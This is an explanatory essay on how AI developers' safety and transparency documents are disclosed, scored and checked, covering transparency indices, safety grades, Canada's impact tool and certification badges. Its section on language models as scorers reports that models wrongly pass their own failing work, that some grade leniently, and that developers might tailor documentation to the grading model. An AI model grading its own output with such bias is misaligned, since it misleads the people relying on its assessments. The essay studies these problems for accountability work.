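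Ding's real example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A competitor could evidently take the warning as an advertisement, but Ding acknowledges that we cannot tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

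The argument also requires readers to know what the developer knows. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Suppose again that 70% of systems comply, and that internal tests give a clear answer for 80% of systems, compliant or not. Out of 100 developers, 56 can prove compliance and do so. Of the 44 that stay silent, 24 have bad results and 20 have unclear ones. Fourteen of those 20 have compliant systems, so a silent developer's system has a 32% chance of complying (14 in 44), whereas the apple argument would put the chance at zero. If only half of the tests gave a clear answer, the chance would be 54%. A developer with a noncompliant system therefore benefits when the industry tests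 little, and may prefer not to run a revealing test itself.

Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts a seller holds, and finds that the seller reports the most favourable ones. A rational buyer allows for this selection, but many real readers do not do so enough, according to an experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021). Participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the participants receiving the information were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, and customers who buy one AI system every few years get hardly any.

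### Claims nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk when lying carries no penalty and nobody can check the claim. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes (Wolitzky, 2024), describes the worst case, in which the sender wants approval whatever the truth. Outcomes in which both sides behave rationally can then be uninformative, and in the simplest yes-or-no case they must be. A developer that wants the sale regardless of quality would write the same declaration for a good system and a bad one, so a sensible buyer ignores it.

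Talk can inform when the two sides' interests partly coincide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the sender will then reveal only a range containing the truth, and that the ranges can be narrower when the two sides' preferences are closer. Suppose a system's reliability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The customer wants to rely on the system to exactly that degree, but the developer wants the customer's reliance to be 0.1 higher. An exact figure would not be credible, because the developer would inflate it. In the standard version that Wolitzky works through, the developer can credibly convey at most whether reliability is above or below 0.3. If the developer wanted reliance to be 0.25 or more too high, it could convey nothing.

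This suggests that readers should put little weight on small differences between unverifiable claims, such as "strong" versus "very strong" safeguards. An admission of weakness deserves more trust, because a developer that wants customers to rely on its system has no reason to invent one.

Comparisons can be credible even from a seller who only wants a sale. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who earns the same from either of two goods tells a customer, who will buy at most one, which is better. The seller has no reason to lie, and the advice raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. A developer could similarly tell an employer which of two ranking tools suits warehouse jobs better. The advice loses its value if one tool has a higher profit margin, and Wolitzky doubts that such honesty would survive even a slight preference for selling one of the goods.

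### When lying does not pay

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats perfectly verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as "two extremes in a continuum". Most statements by AI developers belong somewhere between the two, since somebody might discover a lie and punish it. In the simplest model, a false statement does not pay when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false statement

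If a false declaration brings in $10 million and the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must exceed $200 million to deter it. California's law allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation, so the expected loss is $50,000. Even if detection were certain, that fine would be too small to deter the lie.

The penalty includes lost sales as well as fines. Klein and Leffler (1981) note in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that economists have long regarded reputations and brand names as private devices that make sellers keep their promises when no outside party enforces them. A large developer that depends on repeat business might well lose $200 million in sales after a scandal. A start-up worth $50 million can't lose more than that, so deterring it from the same lie, worth $10 million to the developer, would take a detection chance above 20%.

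The deterrence condition also helps explain the rates in the Bayesian example. Suppose that non-compliant developers would gain different amounts from a false declaration, spread evenly between zero and $10 million, and that the penalty is $20 million. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $1 million, so the 90% of them who would gain more than that will lie. A declaration then gives 72% confidence that the developer complies. With a 40% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $8 million, so only 20% will lie, and a declaration with the same wording gives 92% confidence.

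How often anyone detects a lie depends partly on the cost of investigating. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) uses game theory to model developers, regulators, users and commentators, and finds that the commentators' cost of investigating is a key factor in whether regulators do their job and developers follow the rules. It therefore recommends more openness about developers and regulators as well as about AI systems. Even a document that readers do not trust can lower this cost if it names the test set, the model version and the person who ran the test, because an investigator then has specific details to check.

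Penalties do not deter honest mistakes, because a developer that believes its statement doesn't expect to be penalized. Heavy penalties for false statements might also lead some developers to say less or to avoid tests that could prove them wrong, especially where they lose little by staying silent.

Grossman suggests warranties for qualities that are hard to verify. The seller promises to pay if something easily observed goes wrong, as a carmaker does if the car breaks down. Suppose the maker of the applicant tool promises $5 million to any client whose yearly audit finds a shortlisting rate for women below four-fifths of the men's rate in any job category. If a fair tool has a 10% chance of such a finding and an unfair one 60%, the promise costs the fair tool's maker $0.5 million on average and the unfair tool's maker $3 million. Offering the warranty is therefore evidence that the tool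 is fair. The warranty works less well if the client can influence the result, for instance by changing the tool's settings, and the money would go to the employer rather than to the women the tool wrongly rejected.

### What rewards for documents do to safety work

Even if every statement is true, customers who reward developers for good documents could make systems less safe. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity and creative thinking. Some teachers go further, such as one in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test.

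For an AI developer, the measured task might be writing documents, and the unmeasured task might be looking for dangerous behaviour that nobody has yet thought to ask about. If the same engineers do both, rewarding them for documents means they give up more for each hour they spend on anything else. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) applies similar reasoning to responsible AI programmes and predicts "proxy compliance" when observable signals are cheaper than substantive mitigation and enforcement depends on verifiable evidence.

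Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward makes the argument more exact. Whether rewarding the measured task is worthwhile depends on the sign of

B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value of an extra hour on documents, B₂ is the value of an extra hour of safety work, and d is the number of hours of safety work that each extra hour on documents displaces. (The full formula also reduces the reward when measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.) Let an hour on documents be worth 1 and an hour of safety work 3. If each hour of writing displaces half an hour of safety work, the result is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and customers would do better not to reward documents at all. The break-even point is a third of an hour.

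The paper also shows that a fixed wage with no bonus can be best even when the employer measures one task well, provided that the other task is essential and people will do some of it unprompted. The second condition plausibly holds for safety engineers, many of whom chose the job because they care about the risks. The paper also suggests giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A separate documentation team would leave the engineers more time, but its writers would still need facts from the engineers, and both teams would compete for the same budget.

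The reply to the diversion argument is that writing things down can itself improve practice, which makes d negative in the formula. If an hour of writing prompts an extra twelve minutes of safety work, the result is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and documents deserve a larger reward than their direct value would justify. For example, if a form required shortlisting rates by job, the company with the applicant tool would have to calculate them and would then find the gap in engineering. It would not find the gap by spending an afternoon on a form that asks only whether it has a fairness policy.

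NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) says that internal evaluation tends to improve the management of AI risks, though the effect depends on how a company communicates the results internally and how much its managers care. Its evidence is mostly comments from companies and trade groups, including firms such as PwC that sell assurance services, rather than measured effects. NTIA also cites a warning from BSA, a software industry group, that compulsory publication of internal assessments would lead to "less thorough examinations that do not surface as many issues". BSA has an interest in opposing such a requirement because its members would have to publish their assessments, but its warning fits the theory. An engineer may write a franker report for colleagues than for customers, and private reports could improve safety even if public scoring did not.

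A randomised experiment could test whether scoring developers' documents takes time away from safety work that the score does not measure. A model-hosting platform, for example, could publish document scores for a randomly chosen half of several hundred small developers and leave the rest unscored. Independent testers who did not know which group a developer was in would then test all the systems for faults that the scoring scheme does not mention. Researchers have already randomised incentives in a working assurance system, in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Comparing document scores with safety records would not answer this question because careful developers probably do well on both, so the two could be correlated even if paperwork took time from safety work at every company.

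If the diversion argument is right, the scored developers' documents should improve while their systems do no better, or do worse, in the hidden tests. If writing improves practice, both should improve. Time sheets would help explain the result by showing whether the hours spent on documents came from safety work or from something less valuable, such as sales presentations. The study should also vary the questions, because a request for test results by job and a request for a policy statement may well have opposite effects. The study would be harder to run among frontier developers, because there are too few of them for random groups to be comparable. A scoring body could instead randomly choose each year which questions count towards the published score, then compare the practices covered by those questions with the practices covered by the rest.

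## How documents are turned into scores, and how far scorers agree

A disclosure score reduces a developer's documents to one number or grade. Somebody has to choose the indicators, gather the evidence, decide what earns a point, weight and add up the points, and decide whether the developer may reply. Each choice can change the score even if the documents stay the same.

Suppose a scorer uses one indicator for each of the four statements in the applicant-ranking tool's file, which cover data, training, test results and the risk owner. If any specific statement earns the point, the company scores 4 out of 4. A stricter scorer might also want to know the employers' industries and the shortlisting rates by job, and would give the same file 2 out of 4. If the test results count three times as much as each other item, the stricter score falls to 2 out of 6, or 33%. The company could raise that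 to 3 out of 6 by naming the industries, without changing how the tool ranks applicants.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The index is an academic project that began in 2023. Of its 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. Each indicator has notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory answer.

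Every indicator is worth one point, so a subject's weight depends on how many indicators the team gives it. Twelve indicators cover how developers acquire their data, while only three cover accountability, including whistleblower protection.

The team made several standards stricter in 2025. Developers used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. They must now list the capabilities they specifically optimised in the later stages of training. To get credit for an evaluation that outsiders can reproduce, they must release the code and the prompts. Nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and 55 are new, so a company's score can fall between editions even if it publishes as much as before.

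The team also relaxed some requirements after talking to companies. For instance, developers need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data. A developer that trained its model on a cloud company's computers can earn the point for energy use by stating that it lacks the figure and naming the company that has it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point as long as the developer is clear about the obligation. These rules are fair to developers, but they allow two companies to earn the same point when only one has published its energy use.

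The evidence came from reports written by either the developers or the team. The team contacted 23 developers, and seven agreed to write reports answering each indicator, with four to six weeks to complete them. Ten declined or did not reply. The team wrote reports on six companies it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, using information those companies had already published. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. They know where their information is and can publish new facts in the report, but they may also have been more open to begin with.

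Two team members then scored each indicator independently and discussed any disagreement until they reached a consensus. Every company received its draft scores and had a week to respond initially, and many then exchanged long emails or met with the team. On average, a company clarified, corrected or updated its answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

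Companies' replies correct scorers' mistakes and bring out new information, which is one of the project's aims. But a company has much more reason to contest a point it wrongly lost than to report one it wrongly received. The final score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into its reply, an influence that Wan and colleagues acknowledge is considerable.

### The AI Safety Index

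The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and outside safety benchmark results. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey about information they rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and financial ties to external evaluators, and five companies answered.

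The institute gave this evidence to seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance. Each expert graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains that suited their expertise. The experts graded against absolute standards, so every company could fail. The institute converted the letters into numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, zero for an F), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domains to get each company's overall grade.

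| | Transparency Index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | 9 |
| Indicators | 100, worth one point each | 37, with no fixed weights |
| Main evidence | Reports by the companies or the research team | Public documents, benchmarks, news reports, survey |
| Scorers | Two team members per indicator | Seven outside experts, each grading some domains |
| Disagreements | Discussion until consensus | Averaging |
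| Companies' part | Report beforehand, reply to draft scores | Survey beforehand |

Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters within a domain. Suppose a company tests its models thoroughly but lets no outsider test them before release. A reviewer who cares most about internal testing might give it a B for risk assessment, and one who cares most about independent testing might give it a D. Their grades would average to a C. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers behind a C agreed, or measure how often reviewers agreed overall.

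Because the domains are weighted equally, an indicator can count for more in a domain that has fewer of them. Governance and accountability has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If a reviewer weighted all indicators within a domain equally, each governance indicator would make up about 4.2% of the overall grade and each information-sharing indicator about 1.7%.

The overall grade measures more than disclosure. Some indicators use the results of safety benchmarks that other organisations ran on the models. Others record what a company supports, such as an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. One records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company with complete and accurate documents could therefore still get a poor grade.

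The reviewers, however, have no independent evidence for most of what companies say about themselves, although news investigations and whistleblowers occasionally help. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also notes that companies control what they disclose, so reviewers may struggle to tell poor safety practices from poor disclosure.

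### Canada's formula for risk

Canadian government departments must score themselves when they automate administrative decisions. They use the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The version of 28 May 2026 has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77. A higher score on the risk questions means greater risk. The questions on data and on the decision's impact account for 107 of the 169 risk points.

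The score puts the project at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, for instance on peer review and on how far people must be involved in the decisions. The rule for the final score, which the Secretariat calls the current score, is:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, current score = raw risk score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% or more of its maximum, current score = raw risk score × 0.85.

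Suppose a project scores 132 of the 169 risk points, or 78%. This puts it at Level IV (very high impact, 76% to 100%). If the department's answers on mitigation earn 62 of the 77 points, or 80.5%, the formula removes 15% of the 132 points and leaves 112.2, or 66%. The project drops to Level III (high impact, 51% to 75%).

With 61 mitigation points, or 79%, the department would get no reduction and the project would stay at Level IV, so a single point can change the result by a whole level. The reduction lowers any project with a raw score between 76% and 88% to Level III, and any with a raw score between 51% and 58% to Level II. A project with a raw score of 90% stays at Level IV whatever safeguards the department declares.

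The rule lets declared safeguards reduce the safeguards that the government then requires, though it makes sense to reward departments for having them. The department answers the questions itself and need only be ready to show documentary evidence "upon request". Before the system goes into production, the department must complete the questionnaire again to confirm that the answers match what it built, and must publish the result. Journalists and affected people can then challenge a wrong answer, if they know enough about the system to spot the error.

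The Secretariat's instruction to select the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown is harder to defend. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where that option earns the fewest points, but for risk questions it scores an unknown risk as a low one. In the example, a department that didn't know the answers to questions worth six risk points would score 126, just under 75%, instead of 132, so the project would reach Level III without any safeguards. It would be safer to assume the highest risk until the department knows the answer.

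### Scores that earn a badge

Companies can also use documentation scores in their marketing. UL Solutions, a safety-testing company, scores the documentation of AI products out of 100. According to its *AI Model Transparency Marketing Claim Verification*, the assessment focuses on dataset disclosure, the system's overall architecture and the description of user consent. Products need at least 51 points for the lowest rating, Silver, and at least 81 for Diamond, which UL Solutions describes as "exceptional transparency".

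Lenovo's assistant AI Now held a Diamond rating from September 2024 to September 2026. According to *AI Model Transparency*, UL Solutions' public record of the rating, the evaluation examined how far the documentation aligned with industry standards. The record gives no points by category, so a buyer cannot tell whether the product lost points on security or on environmental information. UL is independent of Lenovo, so the rating has outside backing that a self-declaration lacks. But UL advertises the service as a rating of "transparency and trustworthiness", and a documentation score is much better evidence of transparency than of trustworthiness.

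The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, keeps a public register of cloud suppliers' security self-assessments. In its Valid-AI-ted scheme, a language model grades each answer in a supplier's self-assessment questionnaire, and the supplier receives a private report. Suppliers that pass can display a badge. Alliance members may submit as often as they like, and non-members may revise and resubmit up to ten times.

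The Cloud Security Alliance has since extended the scheme to AI services. Its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* offers the badge "without a third-party audit" and treats independent assessment as a separate, higher level. In *Valid-AI-ted*, Reavis (2025), the alliance's chief executive, presented the score as a sign that a supplier's answers are complete and of good quality. Reavis hoped a later version would use configuration data and audit logs, which would test some of the answers against the supplier's actual systems.

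The private feedback could help an honest supplier find and fix a missing control, but a less honest one can use it to see which sentences to rewrite. Repeated attempts also make passing by chance more likely, as they do when a developer reruns its own tests in private.

### How far human scorers agree

A score is of little use if it depends on who scored the document. The two scorers for the 2025 Transparency Index agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions, compared with about 85% in each of the two earlier editions.

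Raw agreement can flatter scorers, though, because they will often agree by chance when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two people each pass 170 of 200 documents. They both pass 155, both fail 15 and split on 30, so they agree 85% of the time. But if each had handed out the same number of passes at random, they would still have agreed 74.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

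kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here the two scorers agreed on 85% of documents and would have agreed on 74.5% by chance, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.4. The Cloud Security Alliance uses the same figures to warn about automated classification, and calls the result "near-random". That description is too harsh, but both scorers failed only 15 of the 45 documents that at least one of them failed.

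A rough calculation for the Transparency Index is more encouraging. The companies' average score before they replied was about 31 out of 100. If both scorers awarded points at that rate, they would have agreed by chance 57% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.75. But the scorers were on the team that wrote the indicators, and outsiders working from the written notes might agree less.

Deciding whether a document shows compliance with the law is harder than deciding whether it discloses a fact. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested compliance judgements under the EU AI Act in *AIReg-Bench*. Because companies publish almost none of the technical documentation that the Act requires, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts. The model first invented high-risk systems for eight uses, including hiring and credit scoring. It then planned whether and how each system would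 breach one of five articles, which cover risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security, and wrote the excerpt as if it came from the provider's own documentation. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

Six legal experts (law students, graduates and qualified lawyers) attended a training session on the Act. Three of them rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), which produced 360 ratings. They also rated how realistic the excerpts were, with a median of 4 out of 5.

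The experts agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one particularly strict expert and one particularly lenient one, and without them alpha would have been 0.786. The researchers kept both because dropping them afterwards would have overstated the agreement. If a regulator or certifier assigned one reader to each file, a provider's result could similarly depend on which reader it got.

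The experts disagreed most over an excerpt on the risk management of a credit-scoring system, which they rated 1, 5 and 5. The researchers used the median as the reference for their later tests, so the excerpt counts as very probably compliant even though one expert thought it very probably wasn't. That expert may have been wrong, or may have been the only one to notice a breach.

The overall ratings raise a similar doubt. The researchers steered only a third of the excerpts towards compliance, but 43% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The language model may have failed to write some of the planned breaches into the text, or the experts may have missed them. Marking each planted breach before the experts read the excerpts, then counting how many they found, would help distinguish these explanations.

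### Language models as scorers

Marino and colleagues had ten language models rate the same excerpts and compared their ratings with the experts' median, using a version of kappa that penalises large differences much more than small ones. Agreement ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ratings were within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts.

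This does not show that Gemini's ratings were better than the experts'. The median of three ratings is less erratic than a single expert's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. Alpha and weighted kappa are also different measures, and the experts could consult outside sources, while the models were given only the material supplied. But the models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

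Some models rated the excerpts too highly. o3 mini gave a higher rating than the experts' median on 54.2% of the excerpts and a lower one on only 1.7%. Telling another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical reduced its bias but made its ratings less accurate in other respects. Developers who can choose which model grades them have a reason to pick a lenient one. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could write their documentation to suit the model assessing it.

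Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, automated the whole process for public documents. Their program searches the web for evidence on each item, has three language models independently label the documentation "Detailed", "Mentioned" or "Absent", and keeps the majority label. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total, so rescoring a developer after every update would be affordable.

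The Atlas gives more weight to safety. Evaluations of safety problems such as false answers and deception make up 25% of the score, and critical risks such as help with cyberattacks make up 20%. These weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose one developer documents only the two safety areas in detail, and another documents only the basic facts about its model, the inputs and outputs, the hardware and software, and the intended use. The first covers 14 of the 36 items in the published list and the second covers 18, so the second would rank higher if all items counted equally. Under the Atlas weights, the first gets 45 points and the second gets 36.

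Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that developers might concentrate on the sections with the highest weights. They expect the requirement for detail to discourage this, since a passing mention of a safety test scores less than a description of its methods and results. The requirement should discourage empty headings, but a developer can still write at length about a weak test.

The three-model vote has had little validation. Mamirov and colleagues say they validated the program on several types of model, including vision models and open and closed systems. This shows that it can handle different kinds of documents, but they report no comparison with human scorers, so the accuracy of its labels is unknown. If each scoring model were right 80% of the time and made its mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time, but if all three made the same mistakes, the vote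 would be no more accurate than a single model. The three can also choose different labels, leaving no majority.

Wan and colleagues gave an AI agent the narrower job of looking for evidence on the six companies that had not written reports, and compared its findings with the human team's. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 indicators per company and missed information the team had found on eight. It did best on how customers use the models, where the evidence is scattered across many web pages. People did better on data and computing power, which required reading a few long documents closely.

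The team added the useful findings from both searches to its reports. This probably made the scores fairer to the six companies, because a human search alone would have missed some of their disclosures. But the agent also returned material that only looked relevant, and experts had to check each finding.

Models that do decide what counts may favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), examined grading in which a model checks an answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, much as a scorer checks a document against indicators. Some criteria were objective enough for a program to check, such as whether a text avoided commas or whether code passed a test. The researchers could therefore compare how often a model passed its own failing answers with how often it passed failing answers from unrelated models.

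Even on objective criteria, some models were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed answer when it was their own. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, although several models showed no such preference.

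A panel of five models from different families reduced the bias on the objective criteria but did not eliminate it. The bias matters for documentation because a scoring body might grade a developer's file with the same language model that the developer used to write it. Pombal and colleagues did not test developers' documents, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller. A scoring body could measure this by having models from several companies write and grade versions of the same file. Meanwhile, it would be sensible to keep a developer's own models off the panel that scores it. Wan and colleagues used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to search for evidence about Anthropic, but people still decided the scores.

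### Why agreement does not establish truth

The systems in AIReg-Bench are fictional, so there was no training data to inspect and no test to rerun. The experts and the best models still agreed fairly well on which systems complied with the law, which was possible because they were all judging the same text.

Agreement between scorers is not evidence that a real developer's statement is true. Two careful scorers would both give the applicant tool's file its point for consent whether or not the consent forms exist, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

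Adding scorers doesn't correct the error caused by false statements in a company's documents. Suppose a company's practices deserve 50 points, but false statements in its documents would lead a perfect scorer to give it 65. Individual scorers typically miss 65 by 6 points in either direction. If nine of them score independently, their average typically misses 65 by only 2 points. The panel will then be quite sure that the company deserves about 65, which is 15 points too high.

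Poor agreement still suggests that the indicators are vague or the scorers need more training. But dropping every indicator on which scorers disagree would make the score more consistent and could remove the questions that matter most to applicants. For example, almost everyone will agree on whether the file names a person responsible for risk, while experts may well disagree about whether Ruth Adler could really stop a profitable release.

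Designers can do more by awarding points for details that help others check a claim. For example, the Transparency Index requires code and prompts for reproducible evaluations, which let an outsider with access to the model rerun the test and compare the results. The developer gets the point for publishing the code and prompts, whether or not anyone reruns the test.

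## What surveys of developers' documents have found

Of the 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 12 published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat them. Other surveys have similarly found that developers often publish results but seldom the details needed to check them.

### Transparency scores from 2023 to 2025

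The index's average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in the latest edition, published in December 2025. The team changed its methods and the companies it scored over that period, so the averages don't by themselves show that companies became more open and then less open.

In 2023 the team scored ten companies on what they had already published. In 2024 it kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write reports, and 14 did. According to Wan and colleagues, the companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average. If each of these disclosures earned a point, they account for most of the 21-point rise in the average score, which would have been about 41 without them. The public learned more, but the companies may not have changed how they built their models. Several, for example, clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data.

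The fall in scores in 2025 is harder to interpret because the team rewrote or replaced most of the indicators, the group of companies changed, and fewer companies wrote their own reports. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% in 2024.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
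|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |
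| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Index team |

The index's average score fell 17 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, but the average for the nine companies in both editions fell 6 points, from about 55 to about 49. The other 11 points came from the change in which companies were scored. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined averaged less than 22 in 2025.

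Even the 6-point fall combines very different changes. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other seven lost about 15 each on average. Mistral lost the most, 37 points. In 2024 it wrote its own report about a model anyone could download, but in 2025 the team wrote the report, about a closed model.

Stricter indicators probably explain some of the losses, but companies also stopped disclosing some information. Wan and colleagues compared what the same companies disclosed on the same indicators in different years. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but in 2025 it gave no figure. OpenAI stopped naming the company whose computers it used for training. Meta still named the type of chip it had used but no longer said how many.

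### The effect of writing one's own report

The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Much of this gap comes from facts that outsiders would have struggled to find. Among the indicators on data, computing power and other resources, 59% earned points only in company-written reports, compared with about 20% of the other indicators.

Wan and colleagues checked whether the companies that did not write reports were simply more secretive by looking at six indicators that depend on something anyone can see, such as a change log or downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller than in the full index, which suggests that secrecy is only part of the explanation, although six indicators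 are weak evidence.

The effect makes companies harder to compare. Anthropic scored 11 points more than OpenAI even though OpenAI wrote its own report and Anthropic did not, so Anthropic probably does belong ahead, although it did reply at length to its draft scores. DeepSeek scored one point more than Meta without writing a report, and might have finished well ahead if it had written one.

### What companies leave out

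Companies disclose least about their training data. They earned 15% of the available points for describing the data's size, languages, subjects and accessibility, and eight of the 13 earned none. The maker of the applicant-ranking tool is unusually open by this standard, since it gives the size and source of its data. Companies earned 26% of the points for computing power, compared with 69% for their rules on acceptable use.

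Companies are more willing to publish what their models can do than what might go wrong. Nearly all of them published capability results, but only four tested their model for risks before release and published the results when they released it. Only three published evidence that their safeguards work. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which weakens the capability results because a model can do well on questions it has already seen.

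A company's customers seem to affect how much it discloses. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, and the other nine averaged 29. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. But business customers do not always get that information, as Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39.

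### Safety grades in summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its expert reviewers gave no company more than a C+ overall.

| Company | Overall (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
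| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

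The top three companies all got their best grade for information sharing and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans and research for controlling highly advanced AI. They tell the public a fair amount about plans that the reviewers consider inadequate, so they would earn credit on a disclosure score that doesn't reflect the quality of those plans.

The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies had answered for the previous edition. As with the Transparency Index, more responsible companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may itself raise the grade. It does raise it slightly, because answering is one of the indicators. Z.ai answered and finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not, so the order of those two means little.

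Grades can also go out of date when companies change their promises. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger limits. It calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on subjects such as safety testing, watermarks and security. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

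The companies scored lowest on their promise to protect unreleased model weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. Protecting the weights matters because anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

A zero here means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate document from the company. They used no press reports, leaks or outside analysis. They point out that companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A company could therefore have kept its promise on security without earning a point. They also note that the security commitment made little sense for signatories that largely do not develop models.

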